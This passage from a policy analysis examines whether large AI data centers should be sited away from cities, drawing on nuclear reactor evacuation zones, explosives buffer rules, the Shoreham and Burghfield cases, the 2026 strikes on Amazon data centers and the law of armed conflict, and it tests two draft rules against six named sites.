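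A Federal Emergency Management Agency official told the AP that a time limit on evacuations would deprive communities of flexibility. Richard Webster, a lawyer who had fought to close a New Jersey reactor, suspected that the NRC wanted to keep plants open even if the population nearby grew quickly. The NRC can shut a reactor if it finds the emergency plans inadequate and nobody corrects them within four months, but a slow evacuation does not automatically lead to that finding.

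Ten miles may also be too short. During the Fukushima accident, the US government advised its citizens within 50 miles of the plant to leave. The same advice at Indian Point would have applied to 17.3 million people. The NRC's chairman at the time called the 10-mile rule a "planning standard" and said officials would go farther if necessary. But they would have had to evacuate anyone beyond 10 miles without a plan the NRC had reviewed.

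Another possibility is to limit the plant itself. An explosives depot has to store less when someone builds a house inside its required distance. By contrast, the NRC had let more than 90 of the country's 104 operating reactors increase their power by 2011. Under the 1962 dose formula, a 20 percent increase in power would lengthen the distances set by the iodine dose by about 13 percent. The NRC has been reluctant to make reactors cut power when nearby suburbs expand, partly because their owners would lose revenue over decisions made by developers and town councils.

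### Shoreham

Local officials on Long Island used evacuation planning to stop the Shoreham reactor, which they could not block through zoning. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) spent 19 years and nearly $5 billion building the 820-megawatt plant, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Evacuation planning for Lilco's Shoreham plant*. The population of Suffolk County, where the plant stood, nearly doubled between 1960 and 1980. Residents of the island's eastern end would have had to drive west, toward the plant, to evacuate by road.

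After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a new reactor needed an approved emergency plan before it could run at full power. Suffolk County began preparing one in 1982. The next year its legislature decided that no plan could protect the residents, and that adopting one would mislead them into thinking they were safe. The county stopped planning and asked the NRC to end the licensing case. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, also refused to let state officials approve a plan that LILCO had written.

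The company went ahead with its own emergency plan and had to test it in an exercise. Local officials normally take part in such exercises, but the county refused, according to the White House memo *Shoreham Nuclear Plant* (Roberts, 1986). In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could accept a utility's plan without local cooperation, on the assumption that officials would still respond in a real emergency. It licensed Shoreham for full power in April 1989.

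By then LILCO had agreed to hand over the plant to a state agency for one dollar, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*. Richard Kessel, a consumer advocate, told the Long Island Press that Shoreham would have operated commercially without the deal. The local governments' refusal therefore stopped the plant through delay rather than a federal rejection. The cost of the unused reactor grew for years until the company gave up.

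Wikipedia's *Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* puts that cost at $6 billion. LILCO's customers paid most of it through their electricity bills. Many of these customers were the residents the county had wanted to protect. They avoided the risk of an accident but paid for a plant that gave them no electricity.

### A smaller zone for smaller reactors

A reactor with a smaller emergency zone needs the cooperation of fewer local governments. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2023) allowed smaller zones for small modular reactors and other new designs in a rule that took effect in December 2023. Water-cooled reactors with a thermal power above 1,000 megawatts must keep the old zone.

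Under the new rule, the zone covers the area where a person could receive more than 1 rem in the four days after a release and where people would need prompt protection planned in advance. The calculation takes into account how likely accidents are, how quickly they develop, and the weather. If the zone ends at the site boundary, the operator does not need a radiological evacuation plan for the neighbors.

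If a small reactor's worst release would give a person one mile away a dose of 1 rem, its emergency planning zone would cover about 3 square miles instead of 314. Growth in a town five miles away would no longer affect the evacuation plan, and the town's council could not block the reactor by refusing to help with the plan. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NRC Vote Demonstrates Innovative Approach to Regulating Advanced Nuclear Technologies* praised an earlier vote for this approach because it made the rules fit the risk.

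With a 10-mile zone, though, there would already be a plan for the people reached by an unexpectedly large accident. A one-mile zone saves the operator money and leaves nearby landowners free to build, but residents just outside it bear the risk that the calculation is wrong.

### Burghfield

In Britain, the authorities can refuse new homes to protect an emergency plan. AWE, a company owned by the Ministry of Defence, runs the site at Burghfield, near Reading, where Britain assembles, maintains and takes apart its nuclear warheads (AWE, 2026). After Fukushima, British regulations introduced in 2019 required more planning for very unlikely but severe accidents. In March 2020, West Berkshire Council therefore extended the site's emergency zone from at least 1,600 meters to at least 3,160 meters, nearly quadrupling its area.

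The larger zone covered much of a 700-hectare property that planners had earmarked for 15,000 homes, according to Landmark Chambers' *Queen's Bench Division (Administrative Court)* (2021). In December 2020, *Grazeley town plan scrapped, but High Court judicial review may reverse this* (Warren, 2020) reported that the plan for a new town there had been dropped. The developers went to court, arguing that the public had seen only part of the reasoning for the new boundary, and only after the council made its decision. The council and the Ministry of Defence replied that the explanation was adequate and that the developers were ignoring national security to protect their own property. The developers lost, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Council defeats legal challenge to introduction of detailed emergency planning zone*.

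In 2022 the council refused a smaller project of 32 homes on land behind a nursing home about two kilometers from the weapons site, although the council's own plan had set the land aside for housing. A planning inspector overruled the council and granted permission in August 2023, and AWE challenged that decision. The government conceded in January 2024 that an inspector who departs from the nuclear regulator's advice must give cogent reasons, according to Francis Taylor Building's *Secretary of State Concedes Challenge to Planning Permission* (2024). The High Court quashed the permission.

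A second inspector reheard the case and also allowed the homes. Cridland (2024), in *Appeal Decision*, found that up to 77 new residents would make little difference in a zone that already had about 22,000, where emergency services also had to plan for stadium crowds of 24,000. He accepted that the emergency plan could not expand forever, but this was the last site in the zone that the council had set aside for housing, so he did not expect the same circumstances to arise again. He also pointed out that the 2019 regulations had changed how much risk the authorities were willing to accept, without making the weapons site more dangerous.

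Battersby and Kirby, in *New twists in how the 2011 Fukushima disaster fallout continues to affect planning in Berkshire*, took the decision as a sign that planners should weigh the zone but that it did not ban building outright. Ten months later, a minister refused permission for 148 homes at Three Mile Cross, on the other side of the zone.

The Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government (2025) agreed that an accident was very unlikely and that the radiation would probably not physically harm anyone at the new homes. But residents might have to stay indoors for up to 48 hours, some without enough food, and they would need help from emergency services that were already under pressure. Developers also had permission for about 301 other unbuilt homes in the zone. If the nuclear regulator declared the emergency plan inadequate, the weapons site would have to stop operating. The minister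 gave that risk even more weight than the danger to residents.

At the same number of people per home as the earlier project, the 148 homes would have added about 356 people, still only 1.6 percent of the zone's population. The two decisions differ partly in who had to prove their case, and when the evidence is this uncertain, that side is likely to lose. Cridland saw no robust evidence that the new residents would make the emergency plan inadequate, while the minister faulted the developer for not proving that the emergency services could cope.

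The cases also show why encroachment is hard to control one project at a time. Almost any single development looks harmless, but 20 projects of 77 people each would add 7 percent to the zone's population. West Berkshire adopted a stricter policy in June 2025, under which it will probably refuse any development in the zone that the nuclear regulator advises against. AWE wants neighboring Reading to include a similar test in its plan.

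Landowners bear much of the cost, because English planning law generally pays them nothing when an authority refuses permission. People looking for a home also lose. The council that first refused the 148 homes had enough building land for only 1.7 years of housing, compared with the five years national policy expects. The weapons site's operator pays for neither loss, so it has little reason to accept even a small increase in population.

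Near AWE's other main site, Aldermaston, the restrictions affected people who wanted to live on the land themselves. Solicitors Journal's *West Berkshire Council v UK Land Holdings* reports that a judge kept in place an injunction against a traveller site in the emergency zone. She considered the strain on the emergency plan relevant but not decisive.

### Paying neighbors not to build

The American military can instead buy a restrictive easement, a legal right that limits what owners can do with their land. The owner keeps the property and can usually go on farming it, but gives up the right to build homes there. The restriction normally binds later owners too, so it lasts longer than a zoning decision that the next county board could reverse.

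Congress expanded this approach in 2002. Under section 2684a of Title 10 of the US Code, a base can share the cost of land or easements with a state, a local government or a conservation group. The partner usually holds the easement, and the landowner must consent. The Readiness and Environmental Protection Integration program, which carries out these deals, has protected more than a million acres. Most of the deals protect training from noise complaints or preserve wildlife habitat, so the program's size is weak evidence of how well easements protect people from explosions.

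The price of an easement is roughly the value the land loses. Suppose farmland near an ammunition depot would sell for $10,000 an acre if someone could build on it and $6,000 if nobody could. An easement would then cost about $4,000 an acre. For 100,000 pounds of explosives, the required distance to homes is 1,857 feet, and a circle of that radius covers about 249 acres. If the depot owned none of it, easements on the whole circle would cost about $1 million.

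If the government waited until a suburb approached and the building value rose to $30,000 an acre, the same easements would cost about $6 million. The owner could also refuse to sell and wait for a better offer from a developer. The depot would then have to store less, unless some other law let the government take an interest in the land without the owner's consent.

In 1968 the federal government bought and demolished the town of Port Chicago, California, to clear a safety zone around a naval ammunition port.

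Easements suit an explosives depot because the dangerous area is small. At $4,000 an acre, easements on all the land within 10 miles of a reactor would cost about $800 million, even if it were all still farmland. At $24,000 an acre they would cost $4.8 billion, about as much as LILCO had spent on Shoreham while it waited for an evacuation plan.

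## What harm would a siting rule for AI data centers guard against?

A siting rule for AI data centers would need an estimate of how far the harm from an attack could reach, like the one the distance tables give for explosives depots. The 2025 proposal does not include one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the proposal in one paragraph of *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on deterrence. They argue that no major power would let a rival build AI far more capable than its own, because the rival might use it to dominate other countries, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the threat of sabotage would discourage anyone from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

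In their account, a state would start with spying and covert sabotage, and could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centers or their power plants, and finally wider hostilities. They consider physical strikes "likely unnecessary", but they want large data centers built in remote areas so that a strike would not endanger cities. They call this "city avoidance" and compare it to the way the superpowers placed missile silos and command posts far from major population centers.

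Hendrycks and colleagues do not say how remote a data center must be, which data centers count as large, or who would enforce the rule. They make clear that the distance is meant to protect cities, not the data center. In 1942, planners put plutonium plants inland to keep them away from enemy aircraft. By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues advise states not to fortify their data centers, because even a rumor of fortification could alarm a rival.

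### The March 2026 attacks

The first attacks on commercial data centers came during an ordinary war. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at neighboring countries. Drones directly struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026).

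The strikes in the Emirates probably happened on March 1, the date given in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that customers noticed outages that day. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) gives March 2, which is when Amazon confirmed the strikes.

The strikes damaged the buildings, cut their power and started fires, and the water used to put out the fires did more damage. Banking, payments and delivery apps stopped working for some customers, according to Kahn (2026) in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Amazon divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", separate groups of data centers that can take over from one another. The disruption looked limited at first, but the attacks impaired two of the three zones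 in the Emirates at once, as well as one in Bahrain, as Abuwasel (2026) explains in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*.

Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported a second disruption in Bahrain on March 24, and the whole AWS region there was offline in April. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

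On September 15, Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). It was still working on the other two. Most customers in the Emirates had already moved their operations elsewhere, according to *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (Geo News, 2026).

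The number of casualties is uncertain. Amazon did not disclose whether any of its staff were injured, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026), and neither Chan nor Markovic mentions deaths or injuries at the sites. The known harm is therefore mostly lost data and services, and Amazon's customers would have lost those even if nobody had lived near the buildings.

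Iran's motive also seems to have differed from the one in the 2025 proposal. Its Revolutionary Guards said they wanted to identify the data centers' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* interprets the attacks as an attempt to restore deterrence and impose economic costs. Neither explanation involves stopping a dangerous AI project, so the attacks are weak evidence for the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

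They are much better evidence that a physical attack on a data center is worth planning for. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls them the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centers. Iran has since described facilities of Microsoft, Google and other companies as suitable targets, according to The Intercept (2026).

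### Which harms does distance reduce?

A buffer of empty land around a hazardous facility protects the neighbors from blast, flying debris and fire, but not the people inside the facility, as the 2025 explosion in Tennessee showed.

The buffer also has to be measured from the generators and fuel tanks, not just the computer buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues include power plants among the possible targets, and homes could otherwise end up beside them. The fuel could also burn in an ordinary accident, and existing rules for chemical sites give some idea of the distance needed. Britain's safety regulator advises against even a small workplace within 150 meters of the walls around large gasoline tanks. Diesel, the usual backup fuel, is harder to ignite than gasoline, so 150 meters is probably a cautious figure for it.

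Stored gas could matter more. If an operator kept 50 tonnes of propane on site, the EPA's worst-case formula would give

17 × (0.1 × 50,000 × 9.9)^(1/3) = 624 meters

as the distance at which the blast falls to 1 psi.

A nuclear power plant beside the data center would be a more serious problem. The reactor would need its own siting distances. Under Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, the parties to a conflict must also try to avoid placing military objectives near nuclear power stations. A data center that does military work is therefore poorly suited to a site near a reactor, even if both are far from any town.

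Building a data center far from homes doesn't reduce the loss of services when it fails. In 2021 an accidental fire at a data center in Strasbourg, France, took down more than 3.6 million web pages, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). Customers can protect themselves by keeping copies of their data and spare computing capacity elsewhere, so the distance that matters to them is between data centers. Amazon keeps the zones of each region within 100 kilometers of one another so that data moves quickly between them. The zones are far enough apart to withstand most fires, but a single war in the Gulf disabled several of them.

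An attack on a data center can also kill people by cutting off services, for example if a hospital cannot reach its patients' records. A siting rule might prevent every death from the blast and still leave a city without medical systems it needs. Remote siting is therefore at most one part of protecting civilians from such an attack.

### Why reactor rules leave out enemy attack

A siting rule for AI data centers would address enemy attack, which American reactor law deliberately excludes. Section 50.13 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations does not require a company applying to build a reactor to provide "design features or other measures" specifically against attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States.

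The Atomic Energy Commission adopted that rule in 1967, while it was considering two reactors at Turkey Point, on the Florida coast south of Miami. Paul Siegel, who opposed the project, argued that the commission had to take into account an attack from nearby Cuba. The commission saw defense against foreign enemies as the military's job, and thought it impractical to make companies design reactors to withstand the full range of modern weapons. In *Siegel v. AEC* (1968), a federal appeals court upheld the rule, finding that Congress had not meant to make applicants prove that their plants would be safe from enemy attack.

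The exclusion has limits. Reactor operators must defend their plants against a defined level of sabotage, and since 2009 the designers of new reactors have had to assess what would happen if a large airliner hit the plant. In both cases the NRC chose a specific threat instead of requiring companies to prepare for war.

A data center rule would also have to be based on the consequences of an attack rather than its likelihood, because the yearly chance of an attack depends on politics. The people living near Amazon's data centers in the Emirates were in much more danger on March 1, 2026, than a month earlier, although nothing about the buildings had changed. Unlike a consequence-based rule, a risk-based rule would have given a different distance on each date.

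A data center operator could also use the commission's reasoning to argue that defense is the government's job, so the operator should not have to pay for a buffer. But the commission was mainly worried about making a private company build something that could survive modern weapons. A buffer does not require the data center to survive an attack, and its cost comes mostly from land and from building farther from customers and power lines.

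Siting rules for reactor accidents already keep most people some distance away, which also reduces the need to plan separately for attacks. An ordinary data center has no such rule, so it could be built beside an apartment block if nobody considers an attack when choosing the site.

### What Article 58 requires

The law of armed conflict contains a rule close to city avoidance. Under Article 58 of Additional Protocol I, the parties to a conflict must "avoid locating military objectives within or near densely populated areas". They must also try to move civilians away from military objectives and take other necessary precautions. Lawyers have written much less about these duties of the defender than about those of the attacker, according to *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas* (2017).

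All these duties apply only "to the maximum extent feasible". Just Security explains that feasible precautions are those that are practicable, and that a government may consider the success of its military operations. The article gives no distance and does not define a densely populated area. Bahrain has roughly 5,000 people per square mile, ten times the NRC's density criterion for reactors, so its government could reasonably argue that it has few remote sites.

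The protocol does not apply directly to states that have not ratified it, as the Lieber Institute's *Military Objectives by Location* notes. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties, while China, Bahrain and the Emirates are. But customary law, which binds states even without a treaty, also requires feasible precautions to protect civilians from attacks. The United States and China, the two countries most likely to be rivals in advanced AI, therefore have broadly similar duties, though only China has accepted the protocol's wording.

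These duties fall on governments. A company that builds a data center in a city does not violate Article 58, though a government that lets its military use the building might. It is also unclear how much the article requires before a war, because it addresses "parties to the conflict". Once a war has begun, it is too late to move a data center. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urges states to take such precautions in peacetime too.

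### When is a data center a military objective?

Article 58 restricts where a data center can be located only if the center is a military objective. Under the protocol's definition, which the United States also accepts, a military objective must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

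For data centers, the important questions are how the military uses the building now and intends to use it later. The table applies Just Security's analysis to several wartime cases.

| What the data center does | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Processes intelligence or runs AI for military operations | Military objective |
| Does the same work in a building that also serves banks | Military objective, including the whole building |
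| Trained a model that the military now runs elsewhere, and has no further military role | Civilian |
| Stores personnel files of civilian officials with no part in military operations | Civilian |
| Belongs to a company with a military contract but does no military work itself | Civilian |

Amazon's sites in the Gulf could belong in either the second or the last row. The American military uses Amazon's cloud services, but there is no public evidence that it used these data centers. American rules generally require cloud companies to keep government data in the United States or on military bases, unless an official authorizes an exception. The prevailing view is that an attacker who is unsure about a building's use must treat it as civilian. Iran described its own attack as meant to find out what a data center does, but such an attack would strike the building while its use was still in doubt.

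The definition fits the 2025 proposal badly. Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about a project that might one day produce a superintelligence, and a private company could run such a project without doing any military work. A rival might call the future AI a weapon, but according to Just Security, a contribution to military action must be more than speculative. The data center could therefore be a civilian object that nobody may lawfully attack, and the government would have no duty under Article 58 to keep it away from a city.

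Article 58 could cover a small data center in a city center if it processes military intelligence, but Hendrycks and colleagues ask only for large data centers to be remote. A rule based on size would therefore cover different buildings from a rule based on military use.

A government can also comply by moving the military work instead of the building. South Korea has a separate data center for defense documents and plans, and Amazon makes self-contained units for the US Department of Defense. UNIDIR leaves open whether the duty of precaution requires strict physical separation of military and civilian data centers. Separation, unlike distance from homes, would protect banks and hospitals from losing services in an attack on a military data center. It would help less against a rival that wants to stop a civilian AI project, because the project itself would be the target.

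Remoteness may also make an attack on a military objective easier to justify. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. States disagree about whether to count the civilian computers inside a shared building, but they all count the people living next door. Residents of apartment blocks around a data center could therefore make a strike unlawful, an obstacle that might not exist in open country. Hendrycks and colleagues might welcome its absence, because their form of deterrence depends on a believable threat, but the operator and the few people who live nearby have good reason not to.

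### How wide would the buffer be?

The military's explosives tables give a rough estimate for a conventional warhead. They were made for storage accidents, but the blast from a given weight of explosives weakens with distance in much the same way whatever set it off. The table below applies the cube-root formula for homes to three hypothetical weights of explosives. The last column uses the distance at which about half of the large windows facing the explosion survive.

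| Explosives (pounds) | About 5 percent damage to homes (K = 40) | Minimum distance for fragments | Half of large windows survive (K = 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 97 m | 381 m | 363 m |
| 1,000 | 122 m | 381 m | 457 m |
| 2,000 | 154 m | 381 m | 576 m |

Fragments matter more than blast at all three weights. The military's minimum of 1,250 feet, or 381 meters, applies up to 30,000 pounds, so it covers much more than one warhead. It may be longer than necessary, since tests have justified shorter distances for some bombs.

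These figures understate the danger from several separate explosions, because each one throws its own fragments. For someone who stayed outside at the military's limit, ten explosions would raise the chance of being hit from about 1 in 100 to nearly 1 in 10, though people indoors would be safer.

The distances in the tables also apply only to explosives whose location is known. In an attack, a weapon or debris from one could land outside the site, as the strike near Amazon's building in Bahrain shows. A rule would therefore need to add a margin to the 381 meters and measure the total from the outer edge of the site, including its power plant and fuel. No safety table gives that margin. If the authority chose one kilometer, the buffer would be about 1.4 kilometers wide, or a little under a mile.

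For a square site one kilometer on each side, the site and buffer would together cover about 12.5 square kilometers, compared with 3 if the buffer did not include the margin. Most of the land needed would therefore depend on the authority's judgment about the margin, and little of it on the explosives calculation.

A nuclear weapon would require a completely different distance. Explosives tables are not meant for such large explosions, but extending the formula with K = 50 gives a rough idea:

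| Nuclear explosion | Distance to about 0.9 psi |
|---|---|
| 10 kilotons | 4 km |
| 100 kilotons | 9 km |
| 1 megaton | 20 km |

The largest figure is close to the one in the Office of Technology Assessment's study, which estimated that a one-megaton explosion in the air would produce a blast pressure of 1 psi at 11.6 miles (about 19 kilometers). These distances don't account for radioactive fallout, which can kill people much farther downwind. With a 20-kilometer buffer, the same square site would need more than 1,300 square kilometers.

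The comparison with missile silos is therefore misleading about distance. The superpowers expected nuclear weapons to hit their silos, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues mainly describe sabotage and, at worst, a limited strike on a data center. A rule that protected people only from a conventional warhead could allow a data center a mile from the edge of a city, which few people would call remote.

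## What would the rule say, and which present sites would pass it?

To turn city avoidance into a rule, a regulator would have to decide which data centers to cover, what attack to assume, how much land to keep empty and how many people may live beyond it. The regulator would also have to decide how to treat on-site power plants and existing data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues settle none of this, so the two drafts below rely on choices that a regulator might reasonably make differently.

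### Which data centers would it cover?

A regulator could measure a data center by its power, by its computing capacity or by whether it trains new models. Power is the easiest to check. Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, a public database from a nonprofit research institute, estimates it for 99 sites from satellite images, permits and other evidence. Their combined IT power, meaning the capacity to run the computers alone, is 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent, so a rule has to specify whether to include them.

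Computing capacity is closer to what a rival would worry about, but a fixed limit on it would cover smaller and smaller sites as chips improve. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 1.019 million H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts of power, or about 1,240 per megawatt. For the Hyperion data center Meta is building in Louisiana, Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) projects about 2,540 per megawatt by the end of 2029. A limit of 500,000 H100-equivalents would therefore apply to a site of about 400 megawatts with Abilene's chips, but to one of about 200 megawatts with the chips expected at Hyperion.

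Use for training is the criterion that best fits the 2025 proposal, but a data center's use can change in weeks. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data center in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). One data center can also run many jobs at once for different users. A siting rule has to apply before construction, when nobody can be sure what the computers will do in five years.

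Colossus 1 also shows why the rule should use planned power instead of current power. Epoch's estimate for the site fell from 340 megawatts in July 2025 to 268 in September, while the owner was replacing cooling equipment, and returned to 340 in November. If the threshold were 300 megawatts of current power, the rule would not have covered the site for about seven weeks.

Both drafts cover any data center that its owner plans to expand to at least 300 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site that Epoch puts at 350 megawatts could easily have 250, so the regulator would need the owner's design figures for borderline cases.

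### Two draft rules

| Choice | One-kilometer rule | 20-mile rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | 300 megawatts or more of planned IT power; buildings less than 10 km apart count together if they share an owner or operator | Same |
| Postulated event | Several conventional warheads of up to 2,000 pounds each, however unlikely | None; the limit applies whatever the attack |
| Buffer | No homes, schools or hospitals within 1 km of the site's outer edge | None |
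| Density criterion | None | At most 500 people per square mile at every radius out to 20 miles, at approval and five years later |
| Power plants built for the site | Each needs its own 1 km buffer | No separate test |
| Control of land | The operator owns the buffer or holds easements on it | None |
| Existing sites | May keep running, but must pass before expanding by more than 10 percent | Same |

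The one-kilometer buffer is the military's 381-meter fragment distance plus about 620 meters to allow for weapons that miss. The 20-mile rule is the NRC's population-density criterion for large reactors, unchanged.

The clause on power plants matters because operators increasingly build their own. The turbines for Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's larger Memphis site, are just across the state line in Mississippi, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). If the buffer applied only to the computer buildings, an operator could put the turbines beside a subdivision. Power stations that mainly serve the public grid would be exempt, since otherwise any station that sold electricity to a data center might need a buffer.

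Exempting existing sites would still leave most of the capacity projected for 2030 subject to the rule. In early September 2026, a copy of Epoch's records published by Globaïa (2026) showed 13.3 gigawatts in operation and 35.7 gigawatts projected by 2030. Nearly two-thirds of the projected capacity was not yet running. Much of it was already under construction, so the cutoff date would be worth billions of dollars to some companies. By mid-September, Meta had finished three buildings in Louisiana but had no computers running there. The drafts exempt only capacity that is already running, so Meta's Louisiana site would have to pass the rule.

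### Testing the 20-mile rule

The rule allows at most 628,000 people within 20 miles of a site, with lower limits at shorter distances. Epoch's records give each site's location but not the population around it, so the tests below use 2020 census totals for whole cities and counties. The tests treat each site as if its owner were applying today.

Meta's Louisiana site passes. It is in Richland Parish, which had 20,043 residents. That parish and the six that border it, including the one that contains the city of Monroe, had about 255,000. Even if all of them lived inside the circle, the density would be

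255,000 / 1,257 = 203 people per square mile

The site would also pass within the smaller circles. Rayville, the parish's largest town, has 3,347 people and is about seven miles from the site. The limit within that distance is about 77,000 people.

Colossus 2 fails. It is in Whitehaven, a neighborhood on the southern edge of Memphis. Memphis had 633,104 residents, and the Mississippi cities of Southaven and Horn Lake, just across the state line, had another 81,384. Nearly all of them live within 20 miles of the site, so the density is about

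714,488 / 1,257 = 568 people per square mile

This count leaves out Germantown, Bartlett and several other suburbs inside the circle. Colossus 1 is about eight miles away, according to *xAI* in the commercial directory Baxtel. It would fail the rule if more than 56 percent of Memphis's residents live within 15 miles of it, which is very likely.

In Northern Virginia, the site to test is STACK Infrastructure's campus in Manassas, which had 85 megawatts for AI and is due to reach 348. Google has 238 megawatts in Bristow, three miles away, and 77 in Arcola. Neither Google site is large enough for the rule, and they don't count toward STACK's total because the owner is different. Prince William County and the two small cities inside it had 542,195 residents, nearly all within 20 miles of the STACK campus. The campus fails if the 20-mile circle also includes 86,000 of the 1.57 million people in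 Fairfax and Loudoun counties, which it certainly does because Fairfax's suburbs begin less than 10 miles away.

The Abilene site shows why the rule has to apply at every radius. The four counties that make up nearly all of the 20-mile circle had about 180,000 residents, or 143 per square mile, well under the limit of 500. But the data center is about five miles from the center of Abilene, a city of 125,182. The limit allows about 77,000 people within seven miles, so the site fails if more than 61 percent of the city's residents live in that circle. If 80 percent do, the density there is about 650 per square mile. The site probably fails, although a regulator who treated 500 as a preference, as the NRC does, might still accept it.

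Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is the hardest to judge. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its capacity at 170 megawatts, rising to 351 by early 2028, so it would only just be large enough for the rule. It is about 20 miles from the center of Hohhot, and the edge of the circle runs through the city. Hohhot and its surrounding counties had 3.45 million residents, so the site fails if more than 18 percent of them live inside the circle. That seems likely, but confirming it would require population counts by neighborhood.

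### Testing the one-kilometer rule

A census total cannot show whether a particular house is within a kilometer of a fence. It can give a rough idea of how many people to expect there. For a rectangular site, the area of the buffer in square kilometers is

2 × (length + width) × 1 + π × 1²

Based on the coordinates in Globaïa's copy, the Abilene site measures about 2.1 by 1.3 kilometers, so its buffer covers 9.9 square kilometers, or 3.8 square miles. At Taylor County's average of 156 people per square mile, about 600 people would live in the buffer. The true number could be much lower, because the county average includes the city of Abilene.

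Meta's original site is nearly five miles long and a mile wide, according to Fortune (2026). Its buffer would cover about 8.7 square miles and contain about 310 people at the parish's average density. *In Rural Louisiana, Meta's New Data Center Promises Growth* (Anderson, 2025) reports that the site lies between farmland and an elementary school with 200 students. The school alone would make the site fail if the regulator measured the buffer from the site's outer edge. If the regulator measured from the computer buildings instead, an operator with enough land could put much of the buffer inside its own fence, and the result might change.

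| Site | IT power, current and planned (megawatts) | One-kilometer rule | 20-mile rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Louisiana | 0 / 2,064 | Fails because of the school | Passes |
| Abilene | 824 / 824 | Probably fails: about 600 people at average density | Probably fails at about seven miles |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 / 1,531 | Almost certainly fails: nearly 5,000 people | Fails |
| Colossus 1 | 340 / 340 | Uncertain: the site is in an industrial park | Very likely fails |
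| STACK, Manassas | 85 / 348 | Almost certainly fails: about 3,900 people | Fails |
| Horinger | 170 / 351 | Uncertain | Probably fails |

None of the six sites clearly passes both rules. The Louisiana site passes the 20-mile rule because the school's 200 students hardly affect an average over 1,257 square miles, yet they would be among the people most at risk in a strike. The Abilene site probably fails it because of a city that a conventional warhead's blast would not reach. The one-kilometer rule fits the attack it assumes much better.

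The rule would also be cheap to satisfy in rural areas. If Meta bought the homes of all 310 people, assuming 2.5 people per home and $200,000 a home, it would pay about $25 million, or 0.03 percent of the site's projected cost of $78.2 billion. Moving the school would add to that, but not enough to matter. In Manassas, buying 1,300 homes at $600,000 each would cost $780 million, about 6 percent of that campus's projected cost.

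Meta's workers could also move onto the land around the Louisiana site. Meta plans to expand the site to 5 gigawatts, with 7,500 construction jobs and 1,000 permanent ones, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. The construction jobs alone equal more than a third of the parish's population. The area would still easily meet the density criterion, but the operator would need to control the buffer before anyone built housing there.

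### What does remoteness cost?

Suppose a company moves a data center the size of Abilene's to a site 50 miles farther from the grid and the nearest city. Fortune reports that construction of Meta's site could employ 5,000 workers and that the original plan called for 500 permanent staff. The table uses those figures and Epoch's estimate of $31.2 billion for Abilene, but the unit prices, extra pay and length of the delay are assumptions.

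| Item | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Two 50-mile power lines at $4 million a mile | $400 million |
| Two 50-mile fiber routes at $100,000 a mile | $10 million |
| $25,000 a year more for 5,000 construction workers, for two years | $250 million |
| $30,000 a year more for 500 permanent staff, for ten years | $150 million |
| Easements on 2,450 acres of buffer at $4,000 an acre | $10 million |
| Total without delay | $820 million |
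| Six months' delay, at 10 percent a year on $31.2 billion | $1.56 billion |

Without the delay, remoteness adds about 2.6 percent to the cost. For Consolidated Edison, 20 miles of power lines would have added much more, around 13 percent, to the cost of a reactor's electricity. Even long power lines are a small part of an AI data center's budget because the chips are so expensive.

Delay could cost more than everything else combined. The $1.56 billion figure is probably too high, because a company wouldn't buy all its chips months before it could plug them in. But the table leaves out the customers the company might lose to a competitor that opened sooner.

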